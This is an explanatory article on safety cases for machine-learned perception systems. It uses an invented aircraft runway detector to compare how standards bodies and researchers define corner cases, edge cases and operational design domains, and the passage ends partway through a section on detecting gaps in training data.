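# Corner cases and performance limits in safety cases for perception systems

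## Safety cases, perception systems and operating conditions

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Developers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power have long used safety cases, and developers of automated vehicles now write them too. A perception system consists of the sensors and software that turn images or other signals into statements about the surroundings, such as "there is a runway ahead". Most of that software is now machine-learned, and it makes mistakes on some inputs. Some weaknesses are anticipated performance limits, which developers know about before release. For example, a camera performs worse when it faces a low sun. Other failures appear only when unusual conditions coincide, and engineers usually call these corner cases, although standards and research papers define the term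 in several incompatible ways. Developers need a description of the conditions the system was built for before they can tell the two apart.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and context

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something. An argument is the rule that connects the claim to what the developers know or assume. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes a fact. *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (SCSC, 2021) is the reference text for a widely used way of drawing such arguments as diagrams. It adds context, because a claim can be true only in specified circumstances and the diagram has to show them.

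An invented example will make this concrete. Suppose a company mounts a camera in the nose of an airliner, with a learned model that marks the runway in each image as the aircraft descends. The company designs this runway detector for four conditions:

- visibility of 5–50 km
- distance to the runway of 0.5–5 km
- sun angle from the camera axis of 0–180 degrees, where 0 means that the sun shines straight into the lens
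- water film on the runway of 0–3 mm

The product, the ranges and all later figures for it are made up. A three-level fragment of its safety case could look like this.

| Level | Element | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim | The runway detector is acceptably safe as an aid to the crew during landing. |
| 1 | Context | The four ranges above. |
| 2 | Argument | The detector is safe enough if it finds the runway reliably inside the ranges and gives no output outside them. |
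| 2 | Sub-claim A | Inside the ranges, the detector misses the runway in at most 2 images out of 100. |
| 2 | Sub-claim B | A runtime monitor, a function that checks conditions during flight, switches the output off outside the ranges. |
| 3 | Evidence for A | Results on a test set of labelled landing images. |
| 3 | Evidence for B | Results of monitor trials with images from outside the ranges. |

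In this notation, a context attached to a claim applies to the whole argument beneath it, so the four ranges apply to the test images at the bottom even if nobody repeats them there. If the test set contains no wet runways, the evidence covers less than the claim, and a reviewer can find the gap by comparing two rows. SCSC also has a separate symbol for an assumption, a statement that the writers deliberately leave unsupported, such as "Aircraft in this fleet rarely land into a low sun." The diagram shows a sceptical reader where to challenge the argument, but it does not itself prove the claim.

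The context described in a safety case must also remain accurate after approval. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats the description of the system and its environment as the basis for many of the case's assumptions, and holds that developers must maintain the case for as long as the system operates.

### Why a learned perception system makes the context hard to state

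Classical safety cases start from a specification. According to Lee and colleagues, these cases were workable because requirements were precise, analysts could identify hazards systematically, and components gave the same output for the same input. Their criticism is aimed mainly at generative AI, and a runway detector is more predictable. Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a model that no longer learns after release always gives the same answer to an identical image. Any error it makes on an image will therefore recur whenever it processes that image again.

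A learned detector lacks a specification because its developers infer its behaviour from data instead of writing it down. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) illustrates the problem with the question of what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 assumes that engineers have completely specified each component's safety requirements and can check every later step against them. A training set is not an adequate substitute because it contains a finite number of examples, while a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases.

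Engineers can write partial requirements. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives one for pedestrians: no box that the model draws may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that holds the whole person. Engineers can test this, but a car that passes may still not brake in time. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) argued in *The missing link* that proposals for safety cases had not linked the safety of the whole vehicle to the performance of its perception component.

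Pai gives a numerical example of such a step for a camera that warns taxiing pilots of No Entry signs. The safety assessment allows fewer than 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. The software examines 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if it is detected in at least 6 of them. If the model misses the sign in one image out of ten, the chance of 7 or more misses in 12 is about 5 in 100,000, which is well within the target. But this calculation treats the images as independent trials. A low sun can stay in the picture for all 12 images, and a model that misses the sign because of glare in one image will probably miss it in the next. The acceptable error rate per image therefore depends on the conditions in which the aircraft taxis.

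*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dataset for runway detection with images of 1024 by 1024 pixels. A colour image of that size is an array of about three million numbers, none of which is the visibility in kilometres or the depth of water on the runway. Engineers use such quantities to describe a flight, but the model receives only their effects on the image.

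Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, ran into this problem when they tried to translate the conditions of a landing into conditions for a detector. For the aircraft, they had exact ranges for six quantities, including a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a sideways angle of up to 4 degrees. For the images, they started with "the infinite set of all images that could be seen during a landing", which they call unexploitable. They then translated the conditions one by one. Geometry is easy to translate because the aircraft's position and the camera's optics determine where the runway appears in the image. Weather has to become something like a range of contrast and brightness, and that translation is loose because a dirty lens lowers contrast as mist does.

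### Operational domain and operational design domain

Aviation engineers use two terms for these descriptions. The operational domain (OD) comprises all foreseeable conditions in which the complete product must work. The operational design domain (ODD) comprises the conditions for which designers build a system or one of its parts. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues) derives the ODD from the OD. As designers pass requirements down from the product to its parts, they also pass down the operating conditions, so each part gets its own ODD.

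The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2024) adopted both terms in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. Aircraft makers already recorded operating conditions, but EASA argues that the existing practice is not formal enough for systems that contain AI, and that the level of detail that suffices for a whole system is too coarse for the people who collect training data and train the model.

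The ODD comes from the car industry, where the standard SAE J3016 defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) objects that the standard never explains what an operating condition is. Shakeri distinguishes the ODD, which may be an infinite set of situations, from its specification, which is a finite list of statements that picks them out, such as motorways only, no pedestrians, and at most 60 km/h. The four ranges of the runway detector are such a specification. The two industries still use the terms differently. For Shakeri, the operational domain is the world in which vehicles move, and an ODD is always a subset of it. But Kaakai and colleagues allow the ODD of a learned model to be larger than the OD of the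 product, which gives the designers a margin.

The limits of an ODD often reflect the available data rather than the point where the system stops working. Cappi and colleagues limited their ODD to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio, the source of their synthetic images, could not produce bad weather or realistic nights. Their dataset also covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, according to Bougacha and colleagues. *LARD 2.0* includes those airports but keeps the restriction to clear daylight, partly because some of its image sources still cannot render other conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) has the same restriction in its study of vision-based landing, which uses the original dataset. In all this work, the restriction reflects which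 images were available, and how a detector would perform in fog remains an open question.

### Ranges, distributions and expected inputs

An ODD can specify the range of each parameter and how often each value in that range occurs.

Separate ranges for each parameter allow every combination of values within them, such as any visibility from 5 to 50 km with any sun angle, distance and depth of water. Real operating conditions usually cover only some of these combinations. In *LARD 2.0*, the permitted roll, the sideways tilt of the aircraft, is 30 degrees either way at 4.5–6 km from the runway, 15 degrees at 2.5–4.5 km and 10 degrees closer in. A single range for roll would either allow steep banks just before touchdown or exclude ordinary turns further out. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, consider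 such relations between parameters the main reason why ODDs are incomplete. Experts can often name a sensible range, but Christensen and colleagues think it is almost impossible to write down beforehand how the parameters depend on one another, especially where weather is involved.

Their remedy is to derive the region from recorded operation. Each recorded condition xᵢ receives a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. The functions combine into one score:

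α(x) = 1 − ∏ (1 − αᵢ(x))

A condition x belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a set threshold. The resulting region can fit the data in shapes that a list of ranges cannot describe. It still contains no information about how often an aircraft met each condition, because the method first merges near-identical records.

Frequencies matter because of the way a failure rate comes about. Pai defines the failure probability of a model as a sum over all possible inputs:

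P(failure) = Σ e(x) · P(x)

Here e(x) is 1 if the model's output for input x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and P(x) is the probability that x occurs. The model determines e(x), but P(x) depends on the operating environment and changes from one airport to the next even if the model stays the same. Cappi and colleagues make the same point with the weather in Toulouse and Montreal. They call a dataset representative only if it covers the full range of every parameter and matches the specified distribution.

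Suppose the invented runway detector misses the runway in 20% of images taken when the sun is within 10 degrees of the camera axis, and in 0.1% of all other images.

| Source of the images | Share with the sun within 10 degrees | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test set with sun angles spread evenly over 0–180 degrees | 5.6% | 1.2% |
| Airport where most flights land westwards in the evening | 20% | 4.1% |
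| Airport where flights land northwards | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Every image behind these figures lies inside the ODD. Sub-claim A, which allows at most 2 misses in 100, holds on the test set but fails at the airport with the westward evening landings, where the miss rate is about twice the limit. The ODD's ranges do not reveal this failure. One response is to assess the conditions separately before averaging. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of safety-relevant learned components, divides the ODD into situations by weather or light, states a guarantee for each, then combines them into an overall risk weighted by context. This also shows which situations have little evidence.

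Published datasets are not necessarily designed to reflect how often situations occur in service. Bougacha and colleagues drew ten random positions from each of three stretches of the approach, sampling evenly within the permitted ranges. The farthest stretch is 1.5 km long and the nearest is 2.2 km, so an aircraft at constant speed spends about 50% longer in the nearest one, yet both supply the same number of planned images. This is a reasonable way to cover a region, but a miss rate measured on such images cannot be taken directly as the miss rate in service.

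"Expected inputs" must therefore mean the inputs that the designers foresee inside the ODD, including how often each kind occurs. The input ranges determine only whether the detector should have received an image at all. Frequencies are also needed to estimate how much a failure on that image adds to the risk.

### One missed runway, several explanations

Suppose the runway detector misses the runway in a single image. The distance was 4.8 km, the visibility 5.2 km, the sun 6 degrees off the camera axis and the water film 2.8 mm, all within range.

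If the developers had measured the effect of glare before release and recorded it in the safety case, the miss is an anticipated performance limit. The safety case should then state how severe the effect is and how often it occurs, and the crew probably need a warning or a restriction. If the detector works in low sun, in haze and on a wet runway, each alone, but fails when all three occur together, the miss is a corner case, at least for those who define the term by combinations of conditions. Tests that varied one parameter at a time would never have found it. If the visibility had been 4 km, the image would have been an out-of-domain input, which the detector should never have received, and the evidence in doubt would be that for sub-claim B, about the monitor.

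These labels depend on how the ODD is defined and measured. By raising the lower limit of visibility from 5 to 6 km, the company could make the original image an out-of-domain input without changing the camera or the model. Measurement error can also change the label. Bougacha and colleagues found that an aircraft position near the edge of their ODD could fall inside it with one map source and outside it with another, because the sources place the same runway in slightly different spots. They added an "Extended ODD" band with tolerance margins around the edge. A snow-covered runway in clear air can satisfy all four ranges, with a water film of 0 mm, even if the company never considered snow.

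When the detector fails on an image, the failure may reflect a limit that the designers declared, a corner case, or an input that the detector should never have received. This classification determines which tests the developers still have to run, what they have to change, and whether a certification authority can accept the remaining weakness.

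## Corner cases defined by operating parameters

Many definitions of a corner case are based on the parameters of the ODD, such as visibility and sun angle. Some definitions classify an image as a corner case if its parameter values are at the limits of their ranges, others if the values or their combinations seldom occur. These criteria can give opposite answers, as two invented images from the runway detector show.

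| | Visibility | Distance | Sun angle | Water film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD range | 5–50 km | 0.5–5 km | 0–180 degrees | 0–3 mm |
| Image A | 5 km | 5 km | 70 degrees | 0.2 mm |
| Image B | 20 km | 2 km | 8 degrees | 1 mm |

Image A comes from an airport with frequent haze. It was taken at the lowest visibility and greatest distance the ODD permits, but crews who land there see this view almost every day. All four values of image B lie inside their ranges, but in the company's flight records the sun is rarely that close to the camera axis, and the runway rarely has that much water on it.

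### The older engineering usage

Long before the term reached automated driving, engineers used "corner case" for a problem that occurs only outside normal operating parameters, especially when several conditions are extreme at once. The standard example is a loudspeaker that distorts only at full volume, with the bass turned fully up, in humid air. The name comes from plotting the permitted ranges of two parameters, which form a rectangle. A point with one parameter at its limit lies on an edge, and a point with both at their limits lies at a corner.

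"Outside normal operating parameters" is ambiguous because "normal" can mean either usual or permitted. The loudspeaker example only makes sense if the settings are unusual but permitted. Few people play a loudspeaker at full volume, but the volume control allows it, so the manufacturer has to account for it. If "normal" meant the permitted range instead, a corner case would be an out-of-domain input, and a safety case could rely on switching the system off.

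Chip designers emphasize combinations of conditions. In *Corner-Case Conditions Will Get You Every Time*, a post on the blog of chip-design software maker Cadence, tomacadence (2010) wrote that the worst bugs trigger "only when certain combinations of conditions occur". The conditions need not be extreme. Most later definitions for vehicles and aircraft are based on either extreme values or unusual combinations.

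### BSI's changes in 2020

*Corner case* (BSI, 2020), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, lists three successive versions of the definition. The January 2020 version defines a corner case as a scenario with "two or more independent parameter values", each "within the capabilities of the system", that "together constitute a rare condition that challenges its capabilities". A nearly identical sentence appeared in DIN SAE SPEC 91381, a 2019 specification of terms for testing automated vehicles. *Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (sytzekalisvaart, 2021), a set of user-posted notes from a workshop on automated driving, quotes that sentence.

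In June 2020, BSI shortened its definition of "corner case" to "rare but plausible combination of independent parameter values within a scenario". In October, it restored "two or more" before "independent".

The October wording no longer mentions the system's capabilities. Under the January wording, an engineer had to know what a detector could do before calling anything a corner case, and two detectors could have different corner cases. If the company retrained its model until it coped with low sun on wet runways, that combination would stop being a corner case. Under the October wording it remains one, because the weather is as rare as before. Some people in the industry wanted that stability. In the workshop notes, one participant asked for "universal" edge cases that do not depend on the vehicle model, though another doubted that differently configured systems had any common ground. The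 disadvantage is that a rare combination now counts as a corner case even if every detector on the market handles it well.

BSI's entries also leave it unclear whether the combination has to be rare or the values in it. The corner-case entry calls the combination rare. But BSI's *Edge case* (2022), which defines an edge case as a single rare but plausible value, contrasts it with a corner case as "a combination of rare but plausible parameter values". The two descriptions do not cover the same cases. A combination can never be more frequent than its rarest member:

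P(X and Y) ≤ the smaller of P(X) and P(Y)

A combination of rare values is always rare, but a combination of common values can be rare too. Suppose that 20% of the images at an airport show a low sun ahead and 20% show a wet runway, but only 0.3% show both, because rain clouds usually hide the sun. A low sun over a wet runway is then a corner case according to BSI's corner-case entry, but not according to the note in the edge-case entry.

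### Combinations of normal parameters

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. The current edition, the third, is UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). Philip Koopman, the principal author of the original version, distinguished corner cases from edge cases in a series of blog posts a year before the first edition appeared. The series includes *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019), which Koopman excerpted from a symposium paper he wrote with Aaron Kane and Jen Black.

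Koopman and colleagues define corner cases as "combinations of normal operational parameters." Their example is an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Designers should expect each of these conditions, though all four may rarely occur together. Other corner cases occur frequently, and Koopman and colleagues expect design teams to find the difficult ones among these during ordinary work.

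They treat edge cases as more important than corner cases. An edge case is a rare situation that "still needs specific design attention" if the vehicle is to handle it safely. The combination of icy road, low sun and pedestrian is an edge case only if it has some new effect on the system's behaviour. If the vehicle copes without special design work, the situation is only a corner case. An edge case can also arise without a combination of conditions, for example from a unique road sign or an unexpected kind of animal on a motorway.

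This differs from the BSI vocabulary, where an edge case is one rare parameter value. Kaakai and colleagues' concept of an edge case also concerns a single parameter, and they note that it differs from the one in UL 4600. According to the sytzekalisvaart notes, a United Nations working group on automated vehicles had drafted a definition of "edge case" that follows Koopman's almost word for word.

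Koopman and colleagues accept that, under their definition, a situation stops being an edge case once a team has found it and designed for it. Any edge cases listed in a finished safety case would therefore be former ones, and the remaining edge cases would be situations that nobody has found. Which ones remain also depends on where and when the team tested. They give the example of an icy road in a tropical climate, which designers might have dismissed as impossible.

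### Extreme values at the corners of the ODD

Kaakai and colleagues define an edge case as a point on the boundary of the operational design domain (ODD) where "exactly one ODD parameter" has its minimum or maximum value, and a corner case as a point where "at least one ODD parameter" has such a value. They divide corner cases into feasible ones, which belong to the intended function and lie at the vertices of the ODD, and infeasible ones, which lie outside the ODD.

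Their example is a learned component that an aircraft uses during take-off. Its ODD has two parameters, speed from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and altitude from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level is a feasible corner. Mach 0 at 15,000 feet is not, because the aircraft would have to be standing on a runway and no airport has one that high. Each value is allowed on its own, but the designers exclude the combination by cutting that corner off the rectangle, which leaves an irregular pentagon as the ODD. BSI would presumably exclude the same point through the word "plausible".

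If a corner case needs only "at least one" extreme value, every edge case is also a corner case, because an edge case has exactly one. Yet Kaakai and colleagues state that their categories are disjoint. When discussing the infeasible corner in the take-off example, they describe corner cases as points where "two or more ODD parameters" take extreme values simultaneously. That wording removes the overlap and is probably what they intended.

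The pentagon may explain the looser phrase, although Kaakai and colleagues do not give this reason. Cutting off the corner creates two new ones. One of them lies on the Mach 0 line below the maximum altitude of 15,000 feet, so it is a vertex of the ODD where only speed is at an extreme. An engineer would call this point an edge case when counting extreme values, but a corner case when looking at the shape.

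The readings differ more when there are more than two parameters. Each of the runway detector's four parameters can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, which gives 3⁴ = 81 patterns. One pattern has no parameter at a limit, and eight have exactly one, so "at least one" covers 80 patterns and "two or more" covers 72. Only the 16 patterns with all four parameters at a limit are vertices of the four-dimensional box. Image A has two parameters at their limits, so it is a corner case under both "at least one" and "two or more", but it is not at a vertex.

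The vertex rule also depends on how the designers drew the boundary. Kaakai and colleagues point out that an oval ODD has no feasible corner cases because it has no vertices. Christensen and colleagues fit the ODD to recorded flights with bell-shaped functions, which generally produces rounded boundaries. A company that replaced its four ranges with such a region could lose all 16 of its corner cases without any change to the aircraft, the weather or the model.

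### Rarity on at least two parameters

EASA defines a corner case as a situation that "occurs rarely" on each of two or more parameters in the ODD of the AI/ML constituent. An edge case is rare on one parameter. In both definitions, "rarely" means that the value has a low representation in the distribution of that parameter. The AI/ML constituent is the learned model together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Neither term was in the glossary of EASA's first concept paper, in 2021. EASA added both in the 2023 draft of the second issue and kept them in the final text of 2024.

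EASA's test applies to each parameter separately. The low sun over a wet runway would not count as a corner case, because neither condition is rare by itself. Each appeared in 20% of images, although only 0.3% had both. Situations that do count can differ widely in frequency. If one value appears in 2% of images and another in 3%, the two occur together in 0.06% of images if they are independent, but in 2% if the first never appears without the second.

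The definition also sets no threshold for "rarely", so an engineer who applies EASA's wording has to choose one, along with the width of the intervals used to group values. Suppose the distances in the detector's images are spread evenly between 0.5 and 5 km, and the company calls a distance rare if its interval contains less than 5% of the images. With 500 m intervals, there are nine intervals with about 11% of the images each, so no distance is rare. With 100 m intervals, there are 45 with about 2.2% each, so every distance is rare.

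The final 2024 version adds an entry that was not in the 2023 draft, defining an "infeasible corner case" as a corner case that is not part of the functional intent and is "thus outside the ODD". This fits badly with a definition based on rarity. EASA's ODD consists of ranges and distributions, and the distributions don't cover points outside the ranges, so it makes little sense to call such points rare within them. Assigning them a frequency of zero would make an image with a visibility of 4 km and a water film of 5 mm an infeasible corner case, even at an airport where heavy rain produces these conditions every week.

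The entry makes more sense in the scheme of Kaakai and colleagues, where an infeasible corner case is a corner of the box that the designers cut off. Their wording is almost the same as EASA's, and they wrote it for a joint industry standard whose progress EASA says it follows. EASA most likely took the term from a scheme based on extreme values and attached it to a definition based on rarity. The wording may still change, because EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the concept paper and accepted comments on it until 12 August 2026.

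### The two images under each definition

| Definition | Image A: two values at their limits, both common | Image B: all values inside their ranges, two of them rare |
|---|---|---|
| Older engineering usage | Yes, if the detector fails on it and permitted extremes count as "outside normal" | No, because no value is extreme |
| BSI, January 2020 | No, because the combination is common | Yes, if the detector copes with each value alone but struggles with both |
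| BSI, October 2020 | No, because the combination is common | Yes |
| Koopman and colleagues, 2019 | Yes | Yes, and an edge case too if the combination has a new effect on the detector |
| Kaakai and colleagues, 2023 | Yes by either count of extreme values, but no if it must be a vertex | No |
| EASA, 2024 | No, because both values are common | Yes |

If the company writes in its safety case that the detector passed every corner-case test, a reviewer using the definition of Kaakai and colleagues will assume that the tests included images like A, while one using EASA's glossary will assume that they included images like B. Both could accept the claim, but one of them would be mistaken about the evidence. Only Koopman and colleagues give the two images the same label, because their definition is broad enough to include almost any combination inside the ODD.

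The answers based on rarity depend on which flights are counted. Image A is common at its hazy airport. Across all the airports the aircraft serves, a visibility of 5 km may well be rare, but every approach from further out passes through a distance of 5 km. Image A would then be an edge case by EASA's definition, because only its visibility is rare. Image B can change in the same way. At the airport with the westward evening landings, a low sun is common and only the water film is rare. A safety case that calls an input rare should therefore say at which airports and in which seasons the company measured the frequencies.

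### What each definition is good for

Engineers can list extreme values before collecting any images. The runway detector's four ranges determine its 16 vertices, so two engineers working separately will write down the same list. Listing the vertices can also expose a weak requirement. For example, at "visibility 5 km, distance 5 km" the runway is at the limit of what can be seen, and an engineer may ask whether the ODD should include that combination.

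A parameter value at the limit of its range does not necessarily make an image difficult. A dry runway has a water film of 0 mm, which is the lower limit of that range, so every picture of a dry runway has at least one extreme value. An image with a visibility of 50 km, a distance of 0.5 km, the sun directly behind the camera and a dry runway has all four parameters at a limit. It is a feasible corner case by the strictest reading of Kaakai and colleagues, but it is probably among the easiest images the detector will receive. That reading covers a low sun over a wet runway only when the sun is exactly on the camera axis and the water is 3 mm deep, so it leaves out the milder combination in image B, 8 degrees and 1 mm.

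Rarity is a better guide to where the developers have little evidence. A model has usually seen few training images of a rare condition, and the test set contains few as well. Developers will not see the problem in the overall miss rate. If 0.5% of images have a sun as low as in image B, 2% have as much water, and the two are independent, both occur in 1 image out of 10,000. Even if the detector missed the runway in all of these images, the overall miss rate would rise by at most 0.01 percentage points, while the invented safety case allows a miss rate of 2%.

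Establishing that a condition is rare takes many images, as the same figures show. For a 95% chance of recording a condition at least once, the company needs about 3/p independent images, where p is the condition's frequency. That is 600 images for the low sun and 150 for the wet runway, but 30,000 for the two together. Images from one landing share the same sun and the same water, so the company would really need closer to 30,000 landings. EASA's definition takes less data to apply than BSI's because it needs only the separate distributions, but it misses rare combinations of common values. A new aircraft type has no flight records, so its designers would have to take the distributions from weather archives or from other aircraft.

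BSI's January 2020 definition comes closest to what a safety engineer wants to know, because it singles out combinations that cause the system trouble. However, the engineer can apply it only after testing the system, so it cannot be used to choose the tests. The broad definition of Koopman and colleagues is more useful for that purpose. They suggest testing essentially all corner cases to find the ones in which the combination causes special problems, so a combination can be a corner case under their definition without causing any.

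They also warn that some failures involve no unusual combination. For example, a perception system may fail in a light haze that a person would find unremarkable. If the runway detector missed a runway at a visibility of 15 km, with every other value ordinary, an engineer could search the list of extremes and the table of frequencies and find nothing. Koopman and colleagues would call this an edge case because it exposes a gap in the training data. The image would be nominal under EASA's glossary, which uses the term for ordinary data inside the ODD. Engineers can discover such a failure only from the detector's wrong output or by studying the training data. Other researchers start their definitions from these two sources.

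## Corner cases defined by data and model errors

In Image C, another invented example, the runway detector wrongly reports no runway under ordinary conditions. The aircraft is 2 km from the runway, the visibility is 15 km, the sun is 90 degrees from the camera axis and the water film is 0.2 mm. Crews meet each of these values, and all four together, almost every day.

The earliest definitions of corner cases from machine-learning research describe what is unusual in the scene, while later ones define them by the model's wrong outputs or by gaps in its training data.

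### Unpredictable objects and unusual scenes

In *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019) define a corner case as a situation in which a modern driving system cannot predict a relevant object in a relevant location. All three conditions must hold. An aircraft that suddenly appears in the image is unpredictable, but it is rarely relevant to driving. A pedestrian is a relevant object, but one behaving erratically far from the car's path is not in a relevant location. Sudden events that the system can predict do not count either, because Bolte and colleagues expect the system to deal with them.

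Bolte and colleagues also designed a score for finding such cases in video. One network predicts the next frame, which the software compares with the actual frame. A second network assigns every pixel to one of 19 classes, and only the eight mobile ones, such as people and cars, count as relevant. A large prediction error on a mobile object near the car's path should produce a high score. They concede that the second network will misclassify an unknown object as one of its known classes, and they leave that problem for a later system to solve.

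*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) adopted this definition and sorted corner cases into five levels, ordered by how hard they are, in theory, to detect.

| Level | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The camera signal | Dead pixels; a setting sun that blinds the camera |
| Domain | The general appearance of the surroundings | Piles of snow; traffic on the left |
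| Object | An unfamiliar object | A bear in a residential street |
| Scene | Known objects in unusual places or numbers | A fallen tree on the street; a demonstration |
| Scenario | A sequence of events | A person stepping out from behind a parked trailer |

Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021), in *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving*, extended the scheme to radar and lidar and grouped its levels into sensor, content and temporal layers. Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner (2022), in *One Ontology to Rule Them All*, reproduce the resulting table, which includes interference between radar signals and black cars that disappear from lidar data. The 2021 scheme also has a "method layer" for failures that originate in the learned model, such as overlooked objects.

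Lists of this kind are still in use. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests models that describe dashcam videos, and tells the models to look for visual anomalies, environmental shifts, unexpected objects and rare dynamic events.

The weakness of the levels is that people chose the examples based on what they find unusual or difficult. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, point out that the scheme treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler sell driving systems that work only in traffic jams. The scheme also counts a camera blinded by a setting sun as a corner case, although a safety case may already list it as an anticipated performance limit.

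### Inputs with a wrong or unexpected output

*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, found two meanings of "corner case" in the literature. Some researchers meant rare combinations of input values, as in the parameter-based definitions, and others meant erroneous behaviour. The survey adopted the second meaning, defining corner cases as inputs "that result in unexpected or incorrect behaviour of the AI function".

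This definition suits automated searches. DeepTest, described by Houben and colleagues, alters an image in a way that should leave the correct output unchanged. If a change in contrast also changes the predicted steering angle, the altered image is a corner case. DeepXplore feeds the same image to three networks and adjusts it until their outputs differ. Neither method needs a person to label the altered images, but both can produce images that no camera would record.

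*Corner case data description and detection* (Ouyang et al., 2021) defines an input x as a corner case if the model's output for x plus a small disturbance differs from the correct label of x. The definition therefore covers inputs that the model gets wrong and inputs that it gets right by a narrow margin. The engineer has to choose the largest disturbance that still counts as small.

### Errors weighted by relevance

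An overlooked runway 800 m ahead is more serious than one at 5 km, but a plain count of errors treats them alike. Heidecker, Bieshaar and Sick (2024), in *Corner Cases in Machine Learning Processes*, proposed a formula that takes this into account, the expected relevance-weighted loss. For a model that chooses among a few possible outputs, an input x is a corner case if

min over ŷ of Σ w(x, y, c) · l(y, ŷ) · p(y | x) > τ

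where the sum runs over all possible correct outputs y, and

- ŷ is an output that the model could give
- l(y, ŷ) is the loss, the penalty for giving ŷ when y is correct
- p(y | x) is the probability that y is the correct output for this input
- c is the context of the task, for example the distance to the object
- w(x, y, c) is a weight for how much an error matters in that context
- τ is a threshold that the developers choose.

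The published version has "arg min", which would return an output instead of a loss, but the accompanying text makes clear that the minimum is meant.

Suppose the runway detector must decide whether a strip in the picture is a runway or a taxiway. A wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0. The company sets the weight at 1 beyond 3 km and at 5 within 3 km, and the threshold at 0.4. These numbers are invented.

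| | Distant strip, 4.5 km | Near strip, 0.8 km |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is a runway | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Weight | 1 | 5 |
| Expected loss of answering "runway" | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Expected loss of answering "no runway" | 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 | 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Corner case at a threshold of 0.4? | No | Yes |

The near strip is the corner case because an error there matters more, even though its content is less uncertain. If the weights were equal, neither image would reach the threshold.

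Choosing the weights is therefore a safety judgement, and developers can make it in many ways. *What Does Really Count?* (Breitenstein, Heidecker et al., 2023) combines several criteria, including how crowded the scene is, how soon the car would hit the object and how serious it is to confuse one class with another. It applies the weights to a standard measure of how well a predicted outline matches the true one. In its illustration, the same imperfect outline of a person scores 0.46 with the lowest distance weight and 0.37 with the highest, which applies to people close to the car.

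A more basic difficulty is where the probability p(y | x) comes from. If it is the true probability, the formula measures how ambiguous the picture is, which training cannot change. Yet Heidecker and colleagues also describe corner cases as inputs that would improve the model if the training set contained more of them. In practice, developers have to use the model's own estimates. Heidecker and colleagues therefore stress calibration, which means adjusting a model until its confidence matches how often it is right. They warn that calibration is useless if the data in operation differ from the data used to calibrate the model.

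### Gaps in the training data

Schmidt and colleagues based their definition on the training data alone. They consider the example lists subjective, and they criticise the relevance-weighted loss because its weights are ambiguous and it depends on a particular model. In their definition, a new input x with correct label y is a corner case if

P(x, y) ≈ 0

where P is the distribution of the inputs and labels that the developers collected for training. They distinguish two types:

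- In a semantic corner case, the picture as a whole looks familiar but part of it shows an object that the training data do not cover, such as a bear on an ordinary street.
- In a covariate corner case, the objects are familiar but the whole picture looks different, for example because of snow.

Most of the older levels fit into one of these types, but the scenario level fits only partly. For example, a child who runs out from behind a parked car may look like many children in the training set. Better recognition would not help, because the approaching car's camera cannot see behind the parked one, so the approaching car has to drive slowly there.

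Schmidt and colleagues then built a detector for both types. For unfamiliar objects, they used two existing networks, U3HS and Prior2Former (P2F), which label every pixel and estimate how uncertain each label is. For this part, they show only example pictures, in which both networks picked out a frisbee and a bear, and refer to earlier papers for measurements.

The test for unfamiliar images averages each internal feature that U3HS computes over the whole image, giving one list of numbers per image. New lists are compared with those from the training set in two ways. The first measures the distance to the 50th-nearest training image. The second fits a Gaussian mixture to the training lists and computes its density at the new list. The baseline averages the pixel uncertainties of U3HS and P2F.

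They trained the networks on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes without bad weather, and tested the methods on five other collections. In the table, AUROC is the probability, in percent, that a method rates a random unfamiliar picture as less familiar than a random Cityscapes picture, so guessing would score 50. The false-alarm rate is the share of Cityscapes pictures that the method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

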